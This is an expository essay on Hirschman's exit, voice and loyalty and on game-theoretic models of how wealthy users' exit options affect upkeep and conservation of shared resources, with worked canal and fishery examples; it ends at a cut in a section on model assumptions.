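# When the wealthy can leave: exit options and the upkeep of shared resources

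## Exit, voice and loyalty: the basic ideas

A shared resource is anything that several parties use and must jointly maintain or refrain from overusing, such as a fishery, an irrigation canal, a school system or a safety agreement among companies. Its upkeep is the money, labour or restraint in use that members contribute to keep it going. Members rarely depend on the resource equally. Some can earn a living elsewhere or buy a replacement, usually because they have money. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether these members are less willing to maintain the resource than people who have no alternative. Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), about how customers, members and citizens respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse.

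### Ten farmers and a canal

Suppose ten farmers share an irrigation canal. Clearing and repairing it costs 1,000 a year, however many farms use it, so each farmer pays 100. The water adds 160 to each farm's income, which leaves a net gain of 60. Then one farmer digs a well that is worth 80 a year to him after its own costs, so he leaves the canal. The remaining nine now pay 111 each and net 49. One of them has an offer of work in town that would bring her a net gain of 50 a year. This is less than the 60 she used to gain from the canal but more than the 49 she gains now, so she takes it. The remaining eight then pay 125 each and net 35.

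| Farmers on the canal | Dues per farmer | Net gain per farmer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 9 | 111 | 49 |
| 8 | 125 | 35 |
| 7 | 143 | 17 |
| 6 | 167 | −7 |

The exit option is what a member would get by leaving. The job in town is an outside opportunity, which is an exit option that comes from earning elsewhere. The well is a private substitute, because its owner has bought his own version of what the group provides. The stay condition is that a member stays when the net gain from the shared resource is at least the value of the exit option. Let *b* be what the canal adds to a farm's income, *C* the yearly cost of upkeep, *n* the number of farmers who pay, and *v* the value of one farmer's exit option. That farmer stays as long as *b* − *C*/*n* ≥ *v*.

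The left side of the condition depends on what everyone else does. The woman with the job offer left because another farmer had switched to his own well, although neither her offer nor the canal had changed. If none of the remaining eight farmers has an alternative worth more than 35, the departures stop there. Coming back would take the well owner from 80 to 49 and the woman from 50 to 49, so neither returns. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. It is a poor equilibrium because the ten farmers together now net 410 a year, down from 600. The well owner gained 20 by leaving but moved 100 of dues onto his neighbours. If two more farmers left, each remaining farmer's dues would exceed their gain from the canal, and it would close.

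All this assumes that upkeep costs the same for eight farms as for ten and that one farmer's absence doesn't benefit the rest. But if the canal is short of water, his departure leaves more for the others. If the extra water is worth more than 11 a year to each of the nine, they are better off without him. An exit therefore hurts those who stay only if they lose more from the missing contribution to upkeep than they gain from the reduced use.

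Leaving differs from free riding, which means using the shared resource without contributing. Suppose a farmer keeps drawing water but stops paying. The other nine pay 111, as they do when the well owner leaves, so the first year's accounts look identical. But the free rider still depends on the canal. He loses 160 a year if it silts up or if the others lock his sluice gate, so they can put pressure on him. The well owner would lose nothing if his gate were locked. Fines, exclusion and the fear of collapse, the usual remedies for free riding, all work through dependence, and the exit option removes that dependence.

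### Three ways of withdrawing

A member with money can use up the resource and move on. A farmer with land in two valleys might take more than his share of water, skip the dredging, and shift his crops to the other valley when the canal fails. He gives little thought to the canal's future because he does not plan to be there. Roving fishing fleets are the usual real example. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) discusses an older, related idea, drawing on ethnographies of small bands in the forests and savannahs of Brazil and central Africa. Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families left a chief who demanded too much or handled a food shortage badly, and joined another band. Hirschman suggested that unoccupied and at least minimally fertile land made leaving permanently attractive, and that people who can settle a dispute by walking away put little effort into settling it by politics.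 The parallel is limited, because these families were not rich and they left over quarrels and bad leadership rather than exhausted land. But it does show how open land elsewhere can make people less used to fixing problems where they are.

A member can also buy a private substitute and stop contributing, as the well owner did. City households do this with water. Acey studied how households in Lagos and Benin City cope with poor supply in *Neighbourhood effects and household responses to water supply problems in Nigerian cities*. In her preliminary results, households' reported strategies varied with the range, cost and quality of the alternatives nearby, and exit seemed more common, relative to complaint, in neighbourhoods with many urban migrants and rented flats. Buyers of substitutes withdraw different things. The well owner stops paying dues, while a parent who chooses a private school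 normally keeps paying the taxes that fund public schools but withdraws her attention, her complaints and perhaps her vote for the school budget.

The third way is to threaten to leave in order to change the terms. The well owner could offer to stay if the others cut his dues to 80, which would leave him as well off as with the well. The other nine would then pay 102 each, much better for them than the 111 they would pay if he left, or the 125 that eight of them would eventually pay. He could get his dues down to 10 before the farmer with the job offer would find it worthwhile to leave. The canal keeps all ten members and its full 1,000 of upkeep, but more of the burden falls on those who cannot make the same threat. The threat does not have to be spoken. William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, give the example of the Wallenberg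 family, which controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments, including Social Democratic ones, kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could move its money abroad.

People worried about this kind of leverage long before multinational companies existed. Hirschman traced the worry to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when commerce produced forms of wealth that, unlike land and buildings, could cross a border. Montesquieu listed money, bills of exchange, company stocks, ships and merchandise. Hirschman saw the possibility that such property would leave as a restraint on the absolutist state, so a threat to leave can also protect people from a bad ruler.

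### How exit and voice bring decline to notice

Hirschman's book starts from the observation that firms and public bodies become careless or overstaffed for reasons that nobody planned and that someone could usually put right. He asked what makes the people in charge notice and act. Economists' answer was exit, in which customers take their business elsewhere and revenue falls. Political scientists' answer was voice, the attempt to improve the arrangement from within by complaint, bargaining, voting or lobbying. Hirschman thought that each discipline had neglected the other's mechanism. Among economists, for example, Milton Friedman had proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their views by moving a child from one school to another, without going through what he called "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman objected that parents could express their views more directly by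 stating them.

Exit can warn a firm that quality has dropped, but if almost nobody leaves, management won't notice, and if everybody leaves at once, the firm will go bankrupt before it can fix anything. Hirschman concluded that recovery needs a mix of alert customers, whose departure warns management, and inert ones, whose continued payments give the firm time to make repairs. On the canal, the missing 100 in dues is the warning, and the eight who go on paying allow time for repairs.

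Voice takes more effort than exit and has less certain results, but it carries more information. A farmer who leaves shows the canal committee that something is wrong, while one who speaks at a meeting can say that the third gate leaks. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article that reconsiders his book of the same title, Hirschman (1974) gave this advantage more weight than he had before. His example was day care, where neither parents nor providers quite know what good service is. Providers there need instruction more than punishment, and a parent who leaves silently gives them no instruction. Exit can even fail to reveal that anyone is unhappy if several suppliers are equally bad and dissatisfied customers circulate among them, because each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

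Exit and voice can both warn an organization that something is wrong, but in Hirschman's account exit can also cause trouble, depending on who leaves first. When a price rises, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the product was worth the old price, but when quality falls, the first to leave may be those who valued it most.

A different canal, with unequal farms, shows why. Nine of its farmers grow grain and each gain 130 a year from the water, while the tenth grows vegetables and gains 300. Each pays 100 in dues. Reliable water from a private well would cost 170 a year, which would leave the vegetable grower 130 ahead and a grain grower 40 behind. If the committee raised the dues to 140, the grain growers would leave the canal and the vegetable grower, still netting 160, would stay. If instead the dues stayed at 100 but the water began arriving late, the grain would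 lose 15 in value and the vegetables, which wilt, would lose 100. The vegetable grower would then net 100 from the canal against 130 from a well, so she would dig the well, while the grain growers, still netting 15, would stay.

This result depends on members being able to afford a substitute that is better and more expensive than the shared resource. A vegetable grower without the money to dig would have stayed, however much she cared. Where the only alternative is cheaper and worse, Hirschman expected the most demanding members to leave last. Demanding parents at a declining public school can move their children to a better one, while those at an expensive private school have nothing better to move to, so they stay and fight. Hirschman concluded that voice tends to be strongest where quality is already high, which widens the gap between the top and the rest.

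In the same example, exit also weakens voice. Suppose that pressing the committee to repair the gates takes time and trouble worth 40, and may fail. If the vegetable grower has no well to turn to, success is worth 100 to her, so she should try whenever the chance of success is above 40 percent. Once a well is available, success is worth only 70 more than leaving, so she needs a chance of about 57 percent. After she leaves, none of the nine remaining grain growers has a reason to act alone, because each would recover at most 15 for an effort worth 40. Together they lose 135 a year from the late water, so a joint complaint would be worth more than three times the effort, but each would rather that another farmer made it. Hirschman saw the same difficulty in public life generally, and wrote that some of what looks like apathy is real interest in a policy combined with the hope that someone else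 will do the work.

### Railways, schools and the lazy monopoly

Hirschman came to these ideas by trying to explain why Nigeria's state railway was losing freight to lorries. The railway carried goods such as groundnuts hundreds of miles from the north to the ports, a distance over which it should have had a clear advantage over the road. According to textbook economics, competition should have forced it to improve, but over the years it did not. Hirschman found two reasons. The managers were not afraid of losing revenue, because the treasury covered the losses. And the shippers who suffered most from late and damaged freight, who would have complained the most to the ministries, were the first to switch to lorries. After they left, the railway could stay bad for a long time without a public outcry. He argued that without lorries, the country could not have tolerated such a railway, and the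 politically painful reforms might have come sooner.

Hirschman saw the same pattern in American public schools. When the schools decline, parents who care a great deal about education and can pay for it move their children to private schools. Their departure may put some pressure on the authorities, but it also removes the people most likely to come to meetings, write to the school board and stand for election to it. In his 1978 essay, Hirschman extended the point to whole cities. Some residents can leave far more easily than others because of differences in income and wealth and, in the United States, racial discrimination. He blamed this inequality for the ghettos and the "partial ruin of our big cities".

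Both accounts describe particular cases without a comparison group. Nobody can observe how the Nigerian railway would have performed without lorries, and bad management might have survived under a monopoly too, since the treasury would have paid either way. Data on private schooling later allowed more direct tests. The railway case does establish the possibility that an alternative can protect a bad provider by drawing away its critics, which the simple theory of competition leaves out.

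Hirschman called this kind of provider a lazy monopoly. A textbook monopolist exploits captive customers for profit, and competition is the remedy. The managers of a lazy monopoly prefer a quiet life. They have slack, can do without some customers, and are glad when the troublesome ones leave. A little competition is worse than none here, because the few customers who leave are the ones who would have forced a change. Under a full monopoly they have to stay, which gives them a strong reason to complain. The argument holds only if the provider can survive the lost revenue and is open to pressure from its members, since people gain nothing from being unable to leave a ruler who can ignore them.

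### What holds people back from leaving

If exit is quick and certain while voice is slow and doubtful, one would expect members who can leave to do so nearly every time. Hirschman explained why some stay by pointing to loyalty, an attachment that delays exit and so leaves time for voice. For the vegetable grower, loyalty acts like an extra return from staying. Suppose her family helped dig the canal and belonging to it is worth 30 a year to her. The failing canal is then worth 130 to her, the same as the well. As was the case before she could afford a well, pressing for repairs is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40 percent.

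A loyal member in this sense stays because she expects that she or somebody else will put things right, which distinguishes loyalty from blind faith. She can still threaten to leave, and Hirschman thought the threat is most effective when it comes from a member known to be attached, because everyone can see that she would rather not carry it out. He also argued that loyalty is most useful where it seems least rational, when organisations are so alike that a member could switch with hardly any loss. Without some attachment, members would leave the weaker organisation at the first disappointment. Acey's finding that renters and migrants seemed readier to exit than to complain fits this account, though the association is preliminary and the reason may simply be that they had less standing with the water authority.

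Switching costs, as well as attachment, can discourage people from leaving. Hirschman admitted in 1974 that he had been too quick to treat exit as costless wherever loyalty was absent. If a manufacturer has spent years teaching a supplier to make a specialised part, it would have to pay to train a new one, and the supplier would lose its own investment, so both have reason to talk through their disagreements. In the stay condition, switching costs are subtracted from the value of the exit option. A group can therefore make its members more patient, without appealing to sentiment, by having them invest in things that are useful only inside it.

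The last obstacle matters most for shared resources. A customer who gives up a brand of toothpaste is done with it, but someone who stops helping to produce a public good often has to keep consuming it. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people the public schools educated, hire them, and live under governments they help elect. Hirschman held that a member who sees this will consider the further decline her departure may cause, and may stay longer than the bare comparison suggests. His political example was the high official who disagrees with a policy but stays in office for fear that it would get worse without him. Hirschman was wary of this reasoning because an official can use it to excuse staying through almost anything.

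Wells near unlined canals often draw on water that seeps from the canals. Suppose a farmer's well would be worth 80 to him if the canal kept running and 50 if it were abandoned, while staying in the canal system is worth 60. If he believes that his departure would cause the whole canal to be abandoned, he stays. If he expects the other farmers to keep it running without him, he leaves and becomes a free rider on seepage from a canal he no longer helps to maintain. The difficulty of full exit therefore restrains only those who believe that their own contribution is decisive. Rich members are more likely to be right in that belief, since they often carry a larger share of the upkeep, but they are also better able to buy protection from the decline.

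### The criticism, and what later authors did with it

Hirschman never wrote down a formal model, and critics have complained ever since that his scheme can fit almost any outcome. The sharpest was the political theorist Brian Barry, who in a 1974 review article called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" because it can be invoked whenever people stay when they would be expected to leave. Barry also objected to treating exit and voice as alternatives, since a member makes two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. Hirschman had in mind members who leave quietly or who stay and complain, but members can also complain and leave, or stay and say nothing. Staying silent may well be the most common response, and the book does not properly account for it.

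In 1974, in one of the concessions he made over the years, Hirschman withdrew the assumption that voice is always a burden on those who use it. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 had reminded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake, because joining a movement for a public aim is the closest they can come to having achieved it. Voice should therefore be more common where a matter of public interest is at stake. He suggested that customers stop buying a food product that tastes bad but complain to the company about one that is a health hazard.

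His evidence was the conduct of American universities as shareholders. On ordinary business matters, investors had long followed the Wall Street rule that anyone who dislikes the management should sell the stock. When pollution and racial discrimination became issues around 1970, large private universities mostly kept their shares and tried to change company policy. Guidance from discussions at Yale recommended selling only after voice had failed. These universities were rich and could have sold at almost no cost, but they stayed to argue under pressure from students and faculty, who had no shares to sell.

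Hirschman made a larger concession in 1993, in an essay on the end of the German Democratic Republic. For decades East Germany had fitted his original scheme well. Discontented people left for the West, or the state let them go, and opposition at home stayed weak. But in 1989 the flight of thousands through Hungary set off mass demonstrations in Leipzig and other cities, where some marchers chanted that they were staying. Hirschman accepted that exit and voice could reinforce each other, and that his original model, in which a fixed amount of discontent goes into one or the other, covered only some cases.

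Whether exit and voice reinforce each other in public services is an open policy question. British governments in the 2000s promoted parental choice and parental voice as complementary ways to raise the quality of schools. Wilson (2008), in *Exit, Voice and Quality in the English Education Sector*, used Hirschman's definitions of quality to examine that assumption, particularly the hope that the two together would improve schools for all pupils. The definitions matter because parents can disagree about what a good school is. If those who leave wanted something different from those who stay, the remaining parents' complaints will push the school towards different changes.

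The complaint that Hirschman had no formal model took longer to answer. Scott Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, and later Clark, Golder and Golder built models in which a government and its citizens divide a fixed sum between them. Both concluded, contrary to Hirschman's railway example, that voice has force only when citizens are able to leave. In the model by Clark and his colleagues, the government gives way to a citizen provided that it needs her to stay and she would be better off leaving than accepting the loss. Mark Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, used a similar premise to make a democratic case for exit. He argued that voice in a large society favours the educated and well organised, and that for people with few resources the alternative to voice is silence. He proposed giving everyone, through vouchers and similar means, the exit options that the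 rich already have.

These arguments fit the canal example well. The well owner gets his way, and the eight farmers without an alternative can be made to pay 125. But the same models make Warren's remedy look weaker. A government gives in to a family that controls 40 percent of the stock market because it cannot do without that family. A school or clinic does not depend on any single voucher holder, especially when another is waiting to take the place. Most families will also consider only the few schools within reach, which is closer to Hirschman's case of customers circulating among firms than to a competitive market.

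A more basic reply on Hirschman's behalf is that the lack of an exit helps get people organised, whereas both formal models begin after citizens have organised or take as given whether they will. Luis Medina's *A Unified Theory of Collective Action and Social Change* (2007) opens with a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise water fees fivefold. People cannot do without water, and they cannot escape the fee one by one. If enough of them believe that others will protest, joining in becomes worthwhile, and a quiet population can suddenly turn to mass protest. Neighbours who cannot easily move also know one another better, which makes this shift easier. The ruler can respond before he is about to fall, because he learns from the first signs of unrest how much people can bear, and even a greedy ruler has an interest in not ruining the people he taxes.

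If both sides are right about their own cases, upkeep is better when leaving is very easy or impossible than when it is somewhere in between. Providers respond to departures, or the prospect of them, when leaving is very easy, and to organised complaint when it is impossible. In the wide range between, leaving is too hard for most people to threaten, but the most energetic can go instead of organising, while Barry's silent members stay and put up with the decline. This claim is theoretical, drawn from examples, and assumes that all members of a group find it about equally hard to leave. That assumption fails on the canal, where the well owner can leave much more easily than the eight. Their prospects depend on whether they organise once he has gone or each wait for another to speak.

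## Commons models in which users can leave

The canal in the previous section needed money and labour. In a fishery, a forest or a pasture, upkeep mostly means leaving the fish, trees or grass alone long enough to recover. The farmer with a well stopped paying and took nothing with him, but a fishing company that plans to move on can first catch everything within reach. In *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996) built a small mathematical model of when rich and poor users limit their use, and how this changes if some of them can earn a living elsewhere.

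### Two fishers, two seasons

Two fishers share a stock of *F* fish for two seasons. Each has wealth *e*, which here means boats, gear and working time, measured by the number of fish they can catch in a season. *E* is their combined wealth. Fishing does not use up the boats, so a fisher can send out his whole fleet in both seasons. The fish left after the first season multiply by a growth factor *G* before the second. If the fishers try to catch more fish than there are, they split the stock in proportion to the boats they sent out. Neither has a reason to hold back in the second season, so the only real decision is how much to fish in the first.

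Let *F* be 100, *G* be 3 and *E* be 300. If both fishers wait, the stock grows to 300 and each fisher gets (*e*/*E*)*GF*, which with these numbers equals his wealth. Equal fishers get 150 each, and fishers with wealth of 180 and 120 get 180 and 120. This is the most the pair can get in total, because every fish caught early would have become three.

A fisher may still be tempted to fish in the first season, because he keeps all of a fish he catches then but gets only a share of the three it would have become. Someone who owns half the boats would get 1.5 of those three, so he waits, while someone who owns 80 out of 300 would get only 0.8, so he fishes now. A fisher breaks even at a wealth of *E*/*G*, which is 100 here. Without any exit option, full conservation is a Nash equilibrium only if each fisher owns at least that much.

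Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because restraint is not the only equilibrium. If one of two equal fishers expects the other to catch as much as he can in the first season, he gains nothing by waiting. He does the same, and they end up with 50 each instead of 150.

### Adding a way out

Now suppose a fisher can leave after the first season for an outside opportunity, such as another fishing ground. Its value is ψ(*e*), which may depend on his wealth, since a larger fleet usually earns more elsewhere too. A fisher who means to leave has no reason to spare the fish, so he first catches as many as he can. That is min(*e*, *F*), the smaller of his capacity and the stock. Both fishers conserve only if, for each of them,

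(*e*/*E*)*GF* ≥ min(*e*, *F*) + ψ(*e*).

The left side is his share of the grown stock. The right side is what he would get by stripping the fishery while the other fisher held back, plus what he would then earn elsewhere. This is the same as the condition for staying in the canal example, except that the leaver now takes part of the resource with him. With the numbers above, a fisher who owns at least 100 stays if his wealth is at least 100 plus the value of his exit option.

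Suppose first that both fishers have the same kind of opportunity elsewhere, worth 4√*e*. This option is concave, meaning that each extra boat adds less to its value than the one before, perhaps because the other ground is small. If both own 150, each would get 150 by staying and 149 by stripping and leaving, so both stay. If they own 180 and 120, the richer fisher would get 180 by staying and 153.7 by leaving, and so would stay, but the poorer one leaves because leaving brings 143.8 rather than 120. The richer fisher then has to fish early too, or he would find nothing in the second season. After the race, with both working elsewhere, they have about 114 and 84, which is less than each would have had if both had waited.

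The exit option also makes restraint much harder to sustain. The two users could conserve without it as long as each owned at least 100, but now each must own at least about 149, so nearly any inequality prevents conservation.

The poorer fisher's outside option is worth 10 less than the richer one's (44 against 54), but his stake in the fishery is worth 60 less, so he leaves. If each could instead earn a fixed 40 elsewhere, the fisher with 180 would still stay and the one with 120 would still leave. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan proved that whenever both fishers have the same concave option and wealth affects the outcome, some unequal division will make the poorer one leave.

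Most of the field reports they cite describe the opposite, with large users moving on and small ones staying behind, as in the Texas shrimp fishery and on the pastures of the Sahel, perhaps partly because rich and poor do not have the same opportunities. A trawler can cross to another fishing ground, but a fisher who tried to make the crossing in a small wooden boat might drown.

Suppose only the richer fisher can leave, and leaving earns him a fixed 90. If the two have wealth of 180 and 120, the richer fisher gets 180 by staying and 190 by taking all 100 fish and leaving. The poorer fisher would have waited, since waiting would have given him 120 and he could grab at most 100, but now he has to race for the fish. They split the 100 fish 60 to 40, so the richer fisher ends up with 150, including the 90 from outside, and the poorer one with 40.

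The offer therefore leaves the richer fisher 30 worse off, because it prevents him from credibly promising to wait. Without it, both fishers could have waited and he would have had 180. He would gain if he could commit himself to waiting.

The richer fisher stays if the offer is worth only 70, because stripping the fishery and leaving then brings him 170. He also stays if the offer is still 90 but he owns 200 of the 300, because leaving brings him 190 and staying brings him 200. In the second case he is wealthier than before, yet he no longer strips the fishery. A larger stake gives him more reason to stay and a better exit option gives him more reason to leave, so what matters is the difference between the two. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan make the same point in a note, where they say that the inequality that matters is inequality of wealth relative to exit options.

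Extra wealth for the richer fisher helps only up to a point, because it comes at the expense of the poorer one. At 200 and 100, the poorer fisher is exactly at his break-even point. If he lost one more boat, he would fish early, whatever the richer fisher did. With a one-sided offer of 90, conservation is therefore possible only if the fisher with the offer owns between 190 and 200. Across all distributions, the relation between inequality and conservation is U-shaped, with the best results when wealth is nearly equal or one fisher owns nearly all of it.

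### When the exit option grows faster than the stake

When the exit offer was fixed at 90, extra wealth was a reason to stay. But wealth often improves the exit option too, and beyond some point it may do so quickly. A fisher needs a boat of a certain size to work distant waters, and if he cannot borrow, he must already be rich to buy one. Economists call an exit option convex if each extra unit of wealth adds more to its value than the one before.

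Suppose the opportunity is worth nothing to a fisher who owns 150 or less, and 3 for every unit of wealth above that. At 150 each, neither fisher has anything to gain elsewhere, and both conserve. At 160 and 140, the richer fisher could earn 30 elsewhere, so leaving would bring him 130, and he stays. He breaks even at 175. At 180 his opportunity is worth 90, as in the one-sided case, and he leaves. At 200 it is worth 150, so he would get 250 by leaving and 200 by staying. The extra wealth now makes him leave, whereas it kept him in the fishery when the offer was fixed.

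The second way Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan reconcile their model with the field reports is through convex exit options, which favor equality. With these options, if any division that leaves both fishers with some boats can support conservation, an equal division can too. This may not hold when the options are concave. For example, if both fishers could earn a fixed 60 elsewhere, each would need to own 160 to stay. Two fishers with 150 each would both leave, and the stock could be saved only if one fisher owned nearly all the wealth.

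The two economists note that whether exit options are concave, convex or open only to some is an empirical question. They suggest that a typical option is convex at low wealth, where people can't borrow, and linear at higher wealth, where anyone can put spare money into a bond. If so, a fisher of middling wealth and a very rich one might respond to an extra boat in opposite ways.

### Transfers, taxes and quotas

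Fishers can also make rules. In Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan's model, for example, one fisher can give the other some of his boats before the first season. With the concave option and wealth of 180 and 120, the richer fisher can hand over 30, so that both own 150 and both stay. The richer fisher ends up with 150, less than the 180 he might have hoped for but more than the 114 he would have had after a race, so he has good reason to give boats to the poorer fisher to get him to stay.

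If only the richer fisher can leave, for a fixed 90, the transfer has to go from poor to rich. The richer fisher stays once he owns 190, so the poorer fisher can secure the fishery by handing over 10 of his 120. The poorer fisher then gets 110 rather than 40. The well owner could strike the same bargain with his neighbours on the canal. With the convex option, boats should again move from rich to poor. If the richer fisher gives up 5 of his 180, he has 175, his opportunity is worth only 75, and he no longer gains by leaving.

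A tax on the first season's catch is more robust. If the community can confiscate everything a fisher catches early, he gains nothing by stripping the stock. The richer fisher then compares the 180 from staying with the 90 from the outside opportunity alone, and stays. In this example a tax of just over 10 percent would be enough. A full tax fails only if the outside opportunity is worth more than the fishery, and in that case the fisher can leave without stripping the stock. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan note that limiting the number of boats by licence has the same effect as the tax.

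A penalty for stripping a fishery is hard to collect because a trawler that has stripped one bay can land its catch at a port where that bay's fishers have no say. A deposit paid in advance, which the owner loses if he strips the stock, would serve the same purpose without anyone having to pursue him for payment.

Often only one fisher can punish the other, because he has influence with the chief or can pay for guards. Which fisher needs that power depends on who is likely to leave. With the concave option, the poorer fisher depletes the fishery and leaves, so the richer one needs the power to tax him. Giving the poorer fisher that power would not help, because nothing would stop him from fishing early himself. With a convex or one-sided option, the richer fisher depletes the fishery and leaves, so the poorer one needs the power to tax him. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan connect this with democracy.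 Where a landlord or headman used to enforce restraint, a shift of power to poorer users may weaken conservation for a while if the poor are the ones likely to leave, but it need not do so if the rich are.

The fishers could also agree on how to divide the final catch of 300, whatever their wealth. Without exit options, each needs at least the 100 he could grab early, so both would accept any division that gives the richer fisher between one third and two thirds. If the richer fisher can leave for an outside opportunity worth 90, he needs 190, or 63 percent, while the poorer fisher still needs 100. The richer fisher's share must then be between 63 and 67 percent, which rules out both an equal split and a split in proportion to wealth, which would give him only 60 percent. If his outside opportunity were worth more than 100, no division could satisfy both.

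Agreements about shares also rely on the threat of giving anyone who cheats less of the second season's catch. Neither this penalty nor a locked sluice gate on the canal affects someone who has left.

With the convex exit option described earlier, there are fewer rules to choose from as wealth becomes more unequal. The table shows what the richer fisher would get in each case.

| Wealth of the two fishers | Strip and leave | Equal split | Split by wealth | Most the poorer fisher would concede | Leave, with the early catch confiscated |
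|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 200 | 0 |
| 170 and 130 | 160 | 150 | 170 | 200 | 60 |
| 180 and 120 | 190 | 150 | 180 | 200 | 90 |
| 190 and 110 | 220 | 150 | 190 | 200 | 120 |

An equal split keeps the wealthier fisher in the fishery only in the first row, and a split by wealth keeps him there in the first two. At 180 and 120, the fishers need a division chosen for that particular case. At 190 and 110, no division is acceptable to both, and only confiscation still works, because it lowers the value of leaving rather than raising the value of staying.

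### Why groups use uniform rules anyway

Many communities avoid tailoring shares to individual users. Baland and Platteau (2001), in *Economics of Common Property Management Regimes*, reviewed many case studies and found that village rules usually set equal quotas or equal taxes. Even in preindustrial Japan, where villagers differed a good deal in land and political power, they had fairly equal rights to the common forests and meadows.

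Such rules can hurt the most productive users. *Halting degradation of natural resources* (Baland and Platteau, 1996) gives a numerical example in the section *The distributive effects of regulating common property*. Two people harvest a resource, each one's harvesting harms the other, and one gets twice as much value from a unit of harvesting. The more efficient user earns 0.52 without regulation but 0.32 under the equal quota that maximises their joint income, so he would vote against it. If the two are nearly alike, efficient regulation raises both incomes, from 0.29 to 0.38 and from 0.17 to 0.23. The idea comes from the study of Texas shrimp boats, whose better skippers stood to lose from uniform quotas.

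The more efficient user in this example has no exit option. He objects to the quota because he does well under unrestricted use. An exit option would give him a further reason to object, since he would compare the quota with either unrestricted use or leaving, whichever was better for him. A rule that he would have accepted if he could not leave might then fail.

Baland and Platteau (1998), in *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part II*, concluded that such imperfect rules generally tend to amplify differences in what users gain from regulation. If everybody has to gain, a more unequal group must therefore settle for a smaller improvement in efficiency. Inequality can help when people contribute voluntarily, because someone with a large interest in the resource may provide most of the upkeep alone. Baland and Platteau (1999), in *The Ambiguous Impact of Inequality on Local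 Resource Management*, therefore called the effect of inequality on voluntary provision ambiguous, but found that inequality makes regulation less acceptable.

Groups stick with uniform rules partly because they lack information. If quotas depended on skill or equipment, everyone would have a reason to misreport what they had. Fishermen in Senegal told researchers that skill did not differ among them and that a good season was just luck. The other reason is moral. A share in the commons is often a sign of belonging to the village, so a smaller share looks like a lower rank, and paying someone to give up his share looks like an attempt to buy him out of his birthright.

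Exit options make the information problem worse. In the two-fisher example, the others can see how many boats the richer man owns, but they may not know what the boats would earn elsewhere. If his true offer is 90, he has a reason to claim it is 100, so that he collects 200 fish instead of 190. If they refuse his demand and the offer really was 100, they lose the fishery. The 1996 book describes a related result proved by the economist John Roemer. When users' skills, preferences and endowments are private, no scheme can be efficient, leave everybody at least as well off as before and give them all a reason to tell the truth.

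### Contributing work and taking less

In the fishing model, upkeep and restraint are the same thing. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan point out that giving up a fish and paying for a repair differ little mathematically, though they concede that making people provide something differs in practice from stopping them from taking something. Exit affects upkeep and restraint differently, because someone who leaves a canal stops repairing it but also stops drawing water.

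Baland and Platteau study repairs with a model in which each user receives a fixed share of the benefits and decides how much to contribute. They treat a good exit option as a smaller interest in the common good. Suppose three farmers receive 50, 30 and 20 percent of the benefits of a canal, and the total benefit is 40 times the square root of what they spend on upkeep. Each is willing to spend until one more unit would return him less than it costs, which happens at 100 for the largest farmer, 36 for the second and 16 for the third. Since the largest pays 100 anyway, the other two free ride.

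If he then digs a well and loses interest in the canal, the second farmer takes over and spends 36. Upkeep falls by almost two thirds because the only person who had been paying for it has left. If either of the others had left instead, upkeep would not have changed.

This assumes that the water he gave up is useless to his neighbours. If they receive it in proportion to their shares, the second farmer gets 60 percent of the benefits and is willing to spend 144, more than the largest farmer spent before. When someone stops using a school or a safety inspection, there may be no comparable benefit to pass on to the remaining users.

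In the fishery, a departure helps if the richer fisher leaves before the first season and catches nothing. The poorer fisher, with a capacity of 120, can then catch 60 fish in the first season and leave 40, which grow to 120, and he catches those in the second. He ends up with 180 fish instead of the 120 he would have had with a patient partner. This cannot happen in Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan's model because the outside opportunity opens only in the second season, too late to reduce fishing when the stock most needs protection. Where people can work elsewhere from the start, a good wage may reduce their fishing without any agreement.

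The effect of outside income also depends on what the resource needs from its users. A villager with a well-paid job gives up more by spending a day clearing a ditch, so he is less likely to turn up. But if the group needs cash or patience, Baland and Platteau expect outside income to help. A depleted forest recovers only if people stop cutting for some years. Those who live off it and cannot borrow may be unable to stop, while those with a wage can wait. Reforestation projects in West Bengal and Niger succeeded partly because they compensated poor users for income lost in the meantime.

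The same income can have the opposite effect if the other activity pays better than the recovering resource would. Then a user does best to overuse the resource while returns are high and move into the other activity. He also needs compensation, probably far more than a poor villager, who has every reason to protect his only livelihood. Baland and Platteau saw both poor and rich mobile users in a Ugandan forest that villagers helped to manage. Poor charcoal makers moved from place to place, and rich businessmen from the capital sent trucks to cut timber at night. Neither group had much reason to care about the forest's future, so mobility should not be equated with wealth.

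Outside work can even help a group to adopt a rule. Suppose 100 people use an overcrowded resource and earn 10 each, but would each earn 20 if there were only 60 users. Under a proposed limit of 60, 30 people know they will be allowed to stay, and the other 70 would draw lots for the remaining 30 places. The 1996 book uses these figures to show how a useful reform can fail. Each of the 70 can expect 30/70 of 20, or about 8.6, which is less than 10, so they vote the limit down. If those who lost the draw could find other work that paid 2.5, a quarter of what they earn now, the expected income would rise to 10. If the work paid more than that, the 70 would vote for the limit, provided they do not mind the risk.

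### How much depends on the assumptions

The model has two seasons, two fishers, and boats that catch fish at a constant rate and at no cost. Some of these simplifications overstate how hard restraint is, and others understate it.

Assuming that catches stay constant as the stock shrinks exaggerates the temptation to strip it. In most waters the last fish are hard to find, so a fisher in a hurry will not get all 100. With an offer of 90 and a stake of 180, the richer fisher leaves only if he can take more than 90 fish. If he got only 85 because the rest were not worth searching for, he would stay. The assumption is more accurate for a shoal that sonar can find or a stand of timber than for scattered fish on a reef.

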